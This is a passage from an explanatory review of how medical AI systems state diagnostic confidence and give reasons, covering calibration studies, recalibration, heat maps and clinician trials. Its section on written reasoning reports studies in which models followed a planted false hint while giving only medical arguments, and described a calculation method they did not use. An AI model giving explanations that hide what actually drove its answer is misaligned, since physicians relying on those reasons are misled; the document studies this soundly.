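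That constant would also have had a calibration error of zero, as Dr Adams's did, because calibration error does not measure discrimination. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it does not show which of them caused a poor result, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system was right. It is best to report both scores along with the accuracy and the AUC.

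### How well language models do

Omar and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from five specialties. The models' average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The paper's abstract says the gap for individual models ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but its table lists a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four of the weaker models had slightly higher confidence in their wrong answers. Worse models also tended to have higher confidence overall. For example, Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of 76%.

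Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones are much better calibrated. On the 500 exam questions that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%. Its expected calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o.

Reasoning may be part of the explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mostly non-medical questions. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers could calculate the true chance from American life tables. Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, against 0.15 for the others. But across all the tasks, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, and they showed the same hard-easy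 effect as people. A model's good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on patients who are hard to diagnose.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting a confidence level from the same models. The researchers ran each of 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. For the combined score, they multiplied the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 runs gave answer A with an average confidence of 80%, A scored 48%. The table shows Brier scores for three of the four models. The column for a constant is calculated from each model's accuracy on its first answer.

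| | First answer correct | Constant confidence | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In all three models, stated confidence did worse than a constant. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.53. The combined score raised the AUC to 0.83. It beat the constant for Gemini and GPT-5 but not for Claude. Part of this improvement may be mechanical, because multiplying two numbers below 100% always gives a result lower than either, and these models were overconfident. The combined score would probably make an underconfident model worse calibrated. It also takes 20 runs per patient, which is slow and expensive with a reasoning model.

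GPT-5's calibration error for stated confidence was 0.18 on the ultrasound cases, more than four times its error on the exam questions. The ultrasound cases required it to read images, and it got fewer of them right.

### Confidence that barely changes from patient to patient

Confidence ratings can help a physician decide which patients need a second look only if the ratings vary between patients. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave 318 cases to three low- and mid-priced models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models listed up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The models' ratings were only weakly correlated with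 the confidence of three dermatologists who had assessed the same photographs (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18).

The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so it counted a model's diagnosis as supported if at least one of the dermatologists had listed it. By this standard, even diagnoses given a confidence rating of 5 out of 5 were supported only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures do not prove that the models were overconfident about the patients' actual diseases, because a case that is hard for dermatologists may not be hard for a model, and dermatologists can all be wrong about the same case.

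Diagnoses with higher ratings had more support when the researchers pooled first, second and third choices. The models gave their first choices nearly the same rating every time, so most of that pattern probably comes from their rating first choices above third choices. If so, the ratings would help a physician compare diagnoses for one patient, which the ranking already does, but not decide which patients to refer.

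Confidence can also look sensible on average but fail for one kind of patient. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases in which either Alzheimer-type disease or depression caused the patient's memory problems. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis, and some had missing or conflicting information. Nazzal tested the small model gpt-4.1-nano on each case with three versions of the instructions. On cases with a right answer, the model was correct 93.5% of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUC of 0.88. Its calibration error was 0.15, mostly because its confidence was too low, averaging 78%.

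Five of the model's seven errors involved patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease who also had signs of depression. It was right in only four of nine trials with these patients, but its confidence was still 73%. The exact figures mean little, since the nine trials covered only three different cases. The model's confidence stayed high because conflicting information did not lower it at all, whereas missing information lowered it by about 5 points. A physician who saw only the overall results would expect the model to be too cautious, but it was overconfident about the patients who were hardest to diagnose.

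### When information is missing

Exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them, but patients' records are often incomplete. Tahermazandarani and colleagues first tried to imitate this by adding warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers treated as a failure. But the warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time without a warning and 84% of the time with the strongest one, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

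The other test had more worrying results. The researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19% of the questions and GPT-4o for 38%. GPT-5 was still less dangerous, because its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence for 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

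The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", may have made the models look worse than they are. Removing the right answer from the choices does not remove any facts about the patient, so a model that had produced the correct diagnosis could reasonably reject that option. "None of these" would have been fairer.

Ren and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 on cases with facts removed, giving them as little as a single sentence or exchange from each case, then 20%, 40% and so on up to the whole case. As GPT-4.1 received more information, its average stated confidence and its accuracy rose together, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all three sets of cases. This is encouraging, but each correlation compares only six averages, and confidence can rise with accuracy even when the stated percentages are wrong. On cases adapted from American licensing exams, stated confidence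 was poor at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, and agreement among repeated answers did better.

The MedConf method checks whether a patient's record contains enough evidence for a diagnosis. The model makes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about that disease, and lists the findings the disease should cause. It then marks each finding as supported by, contradicted by or missing from what the patient has reported, and gives more weight to the important ones. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of only 30%, because the record lacked several decisive findings. On one set of cases with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUC was 0.13 higher than the average of 27 existing methods. The final confidence level still comes from the language model, so it needs to be checked against outcomes like any other.

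ConfiDx, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), flags a diagnosis when the patient's hospital note does not meet the diagnostic criteria, but gives no percentage. It uses open models trained on hospital notes and diagnostic criteria. In one example, the output was a diagnosis of acute liver failure with a warning that the note did not rule out earlier cirrhosis. Depending on the underlying model, ConfiDx scored 59% to 66% for recognising uncertainty, while the best of the same models without this training scored 6%. It scored only 21% to 25% for explaining what was missing. Unlike a percentage, this kind of flag helps a physician see what to look for next, but it cannot be used in a threshold calculation.

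### Repairing the numbers

If a system's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, developers may be able to correct it without retraining the system. The usual methods need a calibration sample, a set of patients whose true diagnoses are known and whose data were not used to train the system.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. A T above 1 lowers the system's confidence in its leading diagnosis, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers try different values on the calibration sample and keep the one that makes the true diagnoses most probable overall. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so top-k accuracy does not change.

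Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence level with a single number, T, so it cannot correct every error. Suppose that each of the 100 answers in the earlier example was a choice between two diagnoses. A T of 2.6 would correctly lower the 90% answers to 70%, but it would also lower the 60% answers, which were already accurate, to 54%. The calibration error would still fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Temperature scaling would do little for the skin models, because if every patient gets the same confidence level, changing T only gives them all a different one.

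Conformal prediction changes the list itself. It produces a list that contains the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time:

1. For each patient in the calibration sample, note the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the one that about 90% of patients reach. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, it is the 90th. Suppose this is 15%.
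3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The list gets longer as the system's confidence falls. The method does not require well-calibrated probabilities, because it uses them only to set a cut-off. Poor probabilities only make the lists longer.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients and does not apply to each disease separately. With a cut-off of 15%, the list for the man with indigestion would include non-specific pain, muscle pain and acid reflux, but not acute coronary syndrome, at 10%. If a tenth of patients have the syndrome, a system could leave it out for all of them and still include the true diagnosis for 90% of all patients. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each dangerous disease, but they then need enough patients with that disease in the calibration sample.

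Both repairs assume that new patients resemble those in the sample. A system that has learned from patients of whom 10% have acute coronary syndrome will give 47% after a positive blood test, even in a department where the syndrome is more common and the right figure is 62%. Conformal prediction fails in a similar way. If the patients at a new hospital have more unusual symptoms, perhaps only 75% of their true diagnoses will reach the 15% cut-off. The lists will then omit the true diagnosis a quarter of the time, when the hospital expects a tenth. The screen won't show this error, so someone has to follow up patients at the new hospital and recalibrate the system.

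ConfiDx's developers trained it to recognise uncertainty and used neither repair, but its results show how large such a loss can be. Its average score fell to 50% on notes from a second institution and to 47% on diseases absent from its training data.

### When the system's number is better than the physician's

Language models have a fairly clear advantage over clinicians in estimating probabilities from a short written case and a test result. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with clinicians on problems like those that Morgan and colleagues had set. GPT-4 was more accurate after negative results, but its advantage after positive ones was less consistent. In a follow-up study, Brodeur tested o1-preview, which did only slightly better than GPT-4. The answers to the five scenarios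 in the follow-up came from published evidence that a model could have learned. If a physician already knows the pre-test probability and the likelihood ratio, a calculator can give the post-test probability without AI.

A language model's unchecked percentage for its confidence in a particular diagnosis does not seem much better than a physician's. GPT-4o was about 5 points more confident when right than when wrong, and the French physicians who judged headache cases were about 4 points more confident. The tasks were too different for that one-point difference to be meaningful, and both gaps are too small to help a colleague decide which cases to recheck. Asking a model the same question several times is more useful, at least with the stronger models. If it gives different diagnoses, that is a good reason to doubt all of them, although agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

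A system's confidence level deserves more trust than a physician's when someone has checked it against the outcomes of recent, similar patients, using the same model and instructions. Few physicians have a comparable record of their own confidence. At present, this favours classifiers and simple risk scores for common problems over language models, because developers replace language models every few months and the models' confidence levels change with the wording of the question.

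Even a well-checked confidence level reflects only what is in the record. A physician who notices something the system did not have, such as the patient's pallor, has good reason to adjust the number, and can do so by multiplying the odds of the diagnosis by the likelihood ratio for that finding. But if the physician's alarm comes from the same age, symptoms and test results the system already used, this adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

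## How systems give reasons for diagnoses, tests and treatments

A physician who wants to adjust a system's probability has to know which findings the system has already counted. An explanation can provide this information only if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Systems generate explanations in several ways, and some very persuasive ones have little connection to the answers they accompany.

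### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, used hundreds of rules supplied by experts. Under one rule, if a bacterium was round and Gram-negative (it did not hold a standard stain), MYCIN assigned a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it was *Neisseria*. The 0.8 was a value on MYCIN's own scale of belief, not a probability.

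Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the infection began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to a family of gut bacteria. MYCIN has already established the first three facts. A second WHY displays the next goal, which is to use the family to identify the organism. The user can also ask HOW MYCIN established each fact. It replies "You said so" for the stain, which the user entered, and cites another rule for the oxygen result.

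MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding which condition of a rule had not been met.

These explanations were faithful by design, since the system displayed the same rules it had used to reach its answer, but they were weaker as medical evidence. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding can justify them. For example, one MYCIN rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug stains developing teeth.

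### Scores, counterfactuals, similar cases and heat maps

Most current systems have no readable rules, so developers have to calculate an explanation from how the model behaves.

Feature scores divide the credit for an answer among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a man a 65% probability of acute coronary syndrome after a positive blood test and an abnormal electrocardiogram. It would have given him 10% with neither finding, 40% with only the blood test and 15% with only the electrocardiogram. The blood test adds 30 percentage points if it is added before the electrocardiogram and 50 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. The electrocardiogram adds 5 or 25, for an average of 15. The starting 10% plus 40 and 15 makes 65%. The physician sees a chart with a long bar for the blood test and a short one for the electrocardiogram.

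The popular SHAP method estimates these values for models with many inputs. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the patient's data and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that both methods identify the inputs that mattered most but not what the model has learned about them. They can still expose a bad input. If a nurse's "urgent" mark had raised the man's probability, it would have its own bar.

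A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different answer. For this man it might read, "If the blood test had been negative, the probability would have been 15%, below the treatment threshold." Software finds counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change that alters the result, and anyone can check one by entering the new value. Only the blood test is decisive here, because a normal electrocardiogram would have left the probability at 40%, still above the threshold. The counterfactual describes how the model behaves, not how the man's body works, and lowering the marker in his blood would not help his heart.

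Some systems report on similar past patients, for example "6 of the 50 most similar patients had acute coronary syndrome". The software turns each patient into a list of numbers and finds the lists closest to the current patient's. Those 50 patients are the reason for the system's estimate only if it was calculated from them. If a separate model made the estimate and the software looked up similar patients afterwards, they only illustrate it, and the two programs may measure similarity differently.

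For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that supposedly mattered most. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, calculates how much a slightly stronger signal from each part of the network's internal representation of the image would raise the score for a diagnosis.

### Testing heat maps

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a factor it cites and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also add a factor that should be irrelevant, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

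The standard test of a heat map removes the most highlighted patches of the image first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. *Soft-CAM* (2025), which describes a medical image classifier with a built-in map, removes squares of 33 by 33 pixels. The reverse test starts with an empty image and restores the highlighted patches first.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied both tests to seven kinds of map for a model that classified breast MRI scans. The table shows some of the removal results. Each score is roughly the model's average confidence as patches are removed, so a lower score means a more faithful map.

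| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| HiResCAM map | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout map | 0.35 | 0.34 |

When the researchers painted patches black, the maps did hardly better than random, probably because the network had never seen black squares like these and they disrupted it wherever they were. Leaving patches out of the calculation avoids this problem, and in that test Grad-CAM's map clearly picked out areas that mattered.

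Most of the methods that explained a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed a great deal, so a radiologist could not have judged faithfulness by eye. A map can highlight a tumour simply because tumours stand out in the image. A good score for one network is also weak evidence about another, since the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the faithfulness of these maps was inconsistent across networks and settings.

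Another check is to damage the network until it can no longer classify anything, which should completely change a faithful map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that maps from two existing methods, Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, hardly changed, correlating at 1.00 and 0.92 with the originals. Those maps mostly traced the structure of the image, so they would have looked just as convincing if the diagnosis had been random.

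Some developers design systems to select the important areas of an image before making a diagnosis. The system in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) masks the rest of the image and classifies what is left, so the masked details cannot have influenced the answer. The physician can see which areas the system used, but still does not learn how it interpreted them.

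### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write out its reasons in full sentences, which are much easier to read than a chart or a map. Models often write this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning can then influence the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is faithful only if changing a step affects the conclusion. The conclusion should also depend on the stated reasons rather than hidden ones, and the text should disclose every critical factor. They also ask for sound logic, though they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. In their survey, 14 of 35 medical AI papers made central claims that would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful.

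Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People also sometimes give a plausible account of a process they did not use.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. In one experiment they added a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B".

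| | Correct without a hint | Followed the false hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

This is strong evidence that the explanations were incomplete. The hint decided most of the answers, but someone reading GPT-5's or Gemini's reasons would have seen only medical arguments for the wrong option. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The test is also artificial, since models learn to follow what users tell them and this hint was stated as a fact. In a hospital, though, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a model in much the same way.

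A subtler influence had little effect on the models. In older research, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose option B after seeing examples in which B was always right, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When Afolabi and colleagues tried this, the newer models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

In another experiment, the models had to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones, but it is much weaker evidence than the results with hints. If a patient has five signs of appendicitis, hiding one should lower a physician's confidence without changing the diagnosis. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it could not detect a similar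 drop in confidence.

Overall, the removals reduced accuracy by 1 to 5 points. The paper adds that they improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the rate of improvement on the few questions a model had got wrong with the rate of harm on the many it had got right.

### Reasoning that makes no difference

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important details in exam questions and examined both the models' answers and their reasoning. For example, they changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or a child's age to an old person's. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, which did not mention the new fact.

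Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The worrying result is that the reasoning so rarely took notice of the change. A model might silently consider a new fact and dismiss it, but two further tests make this a less likely explanation for the whole result:

- The researchers deleted, altered or reordered steps in the reasoning and had each model continue from the damaged text. In 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points.
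- They told nine of the models to answer without reasoning first. The typical model did no worse.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not produce the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did produce the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a physician check an answer, as a textbook passage could.

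The 11 models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and many exam questions need only recall. Reasoning probably contributes more to the answers of stronger models on harder cases, where it often improves accuracy. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and damaging the reasoning had little effect on their accuracy either, but the researchers had not saved the text needed to calculate the equivalent of the 72.9% figure for these two models.

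### A brain scan that nobody supplied

Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, found that merely mentioning a brain scan could change a model's diagnoses. They gave 12 open models the clinical records of 1,772 people and asked which people had active depression. Earlier research had found that brain scans are a poor guide to that diagnosis.

The table shows results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The F1 score combines the share of depressed people the model identified and the share of its depression diagnoses that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

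| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clinical record only | 0.15 |
| Record and a statement that MRI data were available, but no scan | 0.73 |
| Record and a false statement that another kind of scan was available | 0.70 |
| Record and a remark about the weather | 0.06 |
| Record, MRI statement, scan and brain measurements | 0.72 |

The whole improvement came from mentioning a scan, not from the scan itself. The mention made the model more likely to diagnose depression in people with and without it. That alone could explain much of the higher score, because a model that diagnosed depression in all 1,772 people would have scored 0.57. The larger models changed little.

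Scores did not consistently fall when the researchers replaced people's scans with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog. Yet Qwen's explanations often cited features of the brain. A psychologist rated 48 of these explanations for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 and were higher for explanations written with scans.

The researchers then trained the model not to mention MRI findings. The suspicious mentions stopped, but the model didn't get better at using the scan, and its F1 score with scans fell from 0.72 to 0.48.

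### What a reason for a test should contain

A system might recommend a blood test for the man with indigestion "to rule out acute coronary syndrome". This names the disease but does not show that the test is worth doing. A full reason gives the probabilities now, how each possible result would change them, and whether the decision would change. On the figures used earlier, it would run like this:

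> The probability of acute coronary syndrome is 10%, and treatment does more good than harm above 20%. About 17% of men like him test positive. A positive result would raise the probability to 47%, so he should be treated, while a negative result would lower it to 2%, so he should not.

A physician can check each of these statements separately. For example, a physician who thinks the man's starting probability is only 2% can calculate that even a positive result would raise it to about 14%, so the test would be pointless.

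Some experimental systems calculate part of this. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), a language model generates plausible results for each available test, and the system calculates how much they would shift the probabilities. It recommends a test only if the expected shift is meaningful. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a similar method that also accounts for the cost of each test or question.

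However, a large shift in probability does not always change the decision. Information theory measures the expected shift in bits. The blood test provides about 0.17 bits for the man who starts at 10% and about 0.40 bits for a man who starts at 60%. But a negative result would still leave the second man at 23%, above the treatment threshold, so doctors would treat him either way. A system that chose tests only by the information they provide would prioritize testing the second man, although only the first man's treatment depends on the result.

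### Whether language models value evidence correctly

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when they have enough evidence for a diagnosis in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They split 1,050 published cases into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point where the evidence first ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

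All nine models often misjudged when they had enough evidence to answer. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99% of cases. Larger models did so less often, but they sometimes kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Switching on the models' reasoning mode made them answer much too soon. The table shows three of the seven models tested in this mode, and its accuracy figures include only the cases they answered.

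| | Too early, reasoning off | Too early, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

A lack of medical knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. Models that had not yet committed to a diagnosis when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct one an average probability of 70% to 86%. But they weighed the evidence inconsistently. Presenting the same early observations in a different order changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, and strengthening a misleading observation reduced accuracy by up to 27 points.

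When the researchers blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points. Some improvement was inevitable, because the decisive result in a published case often comes late. The standard is also stricter than a treatment threshold, because a diagnosis can be probable enough to treat long before the evidence has ruled out every alternative. Waiting can harm a real patient, but it carried no penalty in this experiment.

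The models also did not choose any tests, since the next observation was the same whatever they did. The study therefore provides little direct evidence of their reasons for ordering one. But a model that misjudges the findings it already has will start from the wrong probabilities when it gives reasons for a test.

Feng and colleagues also built a program that makes a model justify its diagnosis before submitting it. A second call to the model checks whether the evidence distinguishes the diagnosis from alternatives, and must support its verdict with exact quotations from the patient's record. With the program, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 61% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 34% to 85%, mostly because it had left 60% of cases unanswered without the program. The quotations show that the cited findings are in the record, but not that they led the model to its diagnosis.

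### What a reason for a treatment should contain

Even when a diagnosis is certain, it does not settle whether to treat. The fact that anticlotting drugs are standard for acute coronary syndrome is only part of the reason to give them to the man with indigestion. He and his physician also need to know how probable the disease is, how much the drugs would reduce his risk of a heart attack or death, and how likely the drugs are to cause a serious bleed. They then have to weigh these according to what he cares about, since a strong fear of bleeding can raise his treatment threshold.

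MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight shows why a system has to state the harm behind a rule. A physician who knows that the danger is stained teeth might accept it for a child with a life-threatening infection and no other effective drug, but could not make that judgement from the age limit alone.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models justify treatments. Xu and colleagues give one example from an exam question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, which may be defensible, but it still justified the choice as a treatment for acute mountain sickness, a different disease.

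Their two clinicians also examined 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer, and both judged the change harmful in 10. An automatic measure that searched for the names of dangerous diseases flagged only 2 of the 75, partly because it missed harmful choices of treatment.

Broader scores do not show whether a system weighs benefits against harms or considers a patient's preferences. The 89% that o1-preview earned for its management plans mainly reflected whether they included the right items, and exam questions like the one about mountain sickness do not describe a patient who could have preferences. A better test would change only the man's history of bleeding, or what he says he fears most, and check whether both the recommendation and the reasons change.

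### Training a model to argue its case

Developers can also train a model to include the parts that a good argument needs. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, used a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into six parts. For the man with indigestion, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Discomfort in the middle of the chest; positive blood test |
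| Warrant (why the data support the claim) | Damaged heart muscle releases the marker into the blood |
| Backing (the knowledge behind the warrant) | Studies of the test in people with and without the disease |
| Rebuttal (the case against alternatives) | Acid reflux would not explain the blood test |
| Qualifier (how sure the claim is) | Medium confidence; no repeat test yet |
| Claim | Acute coronary syndrome |

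The researchers trained small models in three stages, first to list the facts and possible diagnoses, then to defend the leading diagnosis against the others, and finally to state a conclusion with low, medium or high confidence. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote several versions of each part for thousands of cases, and the researchers used the versions that an automatic grader scored highest as training examples.

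To test whether the stated confidence was meaningful, the researchers ran a 3-billion-parameter model five times on each of 50 cases. They compared it with a version trained on the same finished arguments in a single stage.

| Stated confidence | Single stage: answers | Single stage: correct | Three stages: answers | Three stages: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 28.5% | 111 | 14.3% |
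| Medium | 101 | 33.4% | 96 | 43.8% |
| High | 67 | 35.2% | 43 | 82.2% |

Wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%. A little under half of that drop came from the model claiming high confidence less often, and the rest came from it being right more often when it did. After single-stage training, a physician could infer almost nothing from the model's high confidence, but after three-stage training, the few answers it gave with high confidence were usually right. The model was still correct only 37% of the time overall, and 50 cases are too few to show how well the result would hold up elsewhere.

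In a separate evaluation, clinicians scored the medical quality of the three-stage model's arguments at 71 out of 100, compared with 61 for a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct diagnoses. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether removing the cited findings changed the diagnosis, so the model may not have relied on even its well-made arguments to reach it.

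## Whether explanations make physicians more accurate

An explanation can help a physician even if it played no part in producing the answer, for example by pointing to a shadow on an X-ray that the physician had missed. A physician may also get no help from a faithful explanation, because they misread it or have no time to check it. Measuring how often either happens requires experiments with physicians.

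If physicians who see an AI's diagnosis and its reasons do better than physicians who see neither, the diagnosis alone may account for the difference. A fair test gives two groups the same advice and explains it to only one of them. Some of the advice should be wrong, because an explanation might simply make physicians follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### Giving reasons and asking for them

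Clinicians have used simpler decision support for decades, such as reminders that a patient is due for a vaccine. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 trials and found that the systems improved practice in 68% of them. Four features independently predicted success, and giving reasons for the advice was not among them. The advice came automatically as part of the normal workflow, came at the time and place of the decision, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, and was generated by a computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

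The review did find some support for the reverse, requiring clinicians to record a reason when they do not follow a recommendation. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 randomised trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* and likewise found that the odds of success were about 11 times as high for systems that required a reason for overriding the advice.

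That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 64. It also comes from comparing different systems, and those that required clinicians to give reasons may have been better in other ways. The requirement could work by making clinicians stop and think, or by making it more trouble to refuse advice than to accept it. The second effect would be helpful for vaccine reminders, which are nearly always right, but dangerous for a diagnostic system that is wrong in a fifth of cases.

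### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations can help clinicians recognize a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Some cases included an AI model's ratings. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

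The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that unaided clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them, so the maps added at most 1.5 points.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss.

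This result is discouraging because the maps did much of what a faithful explanation should do. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted the patient's bones, which become less dense with age, and not the lungs, where pneumonia would be. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. According to Jabbour, this happened because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A physician who sees coloured patches over the collarbones may conclude that the map is a little blurred. A plain sentence such as "this rating is high because the patient looks over 80" might have made the model's reliance on age harder to miss.

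The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Clinicians in this experiment could review the logic, but being able to do so did not protect them.

### Pointing to the evidence

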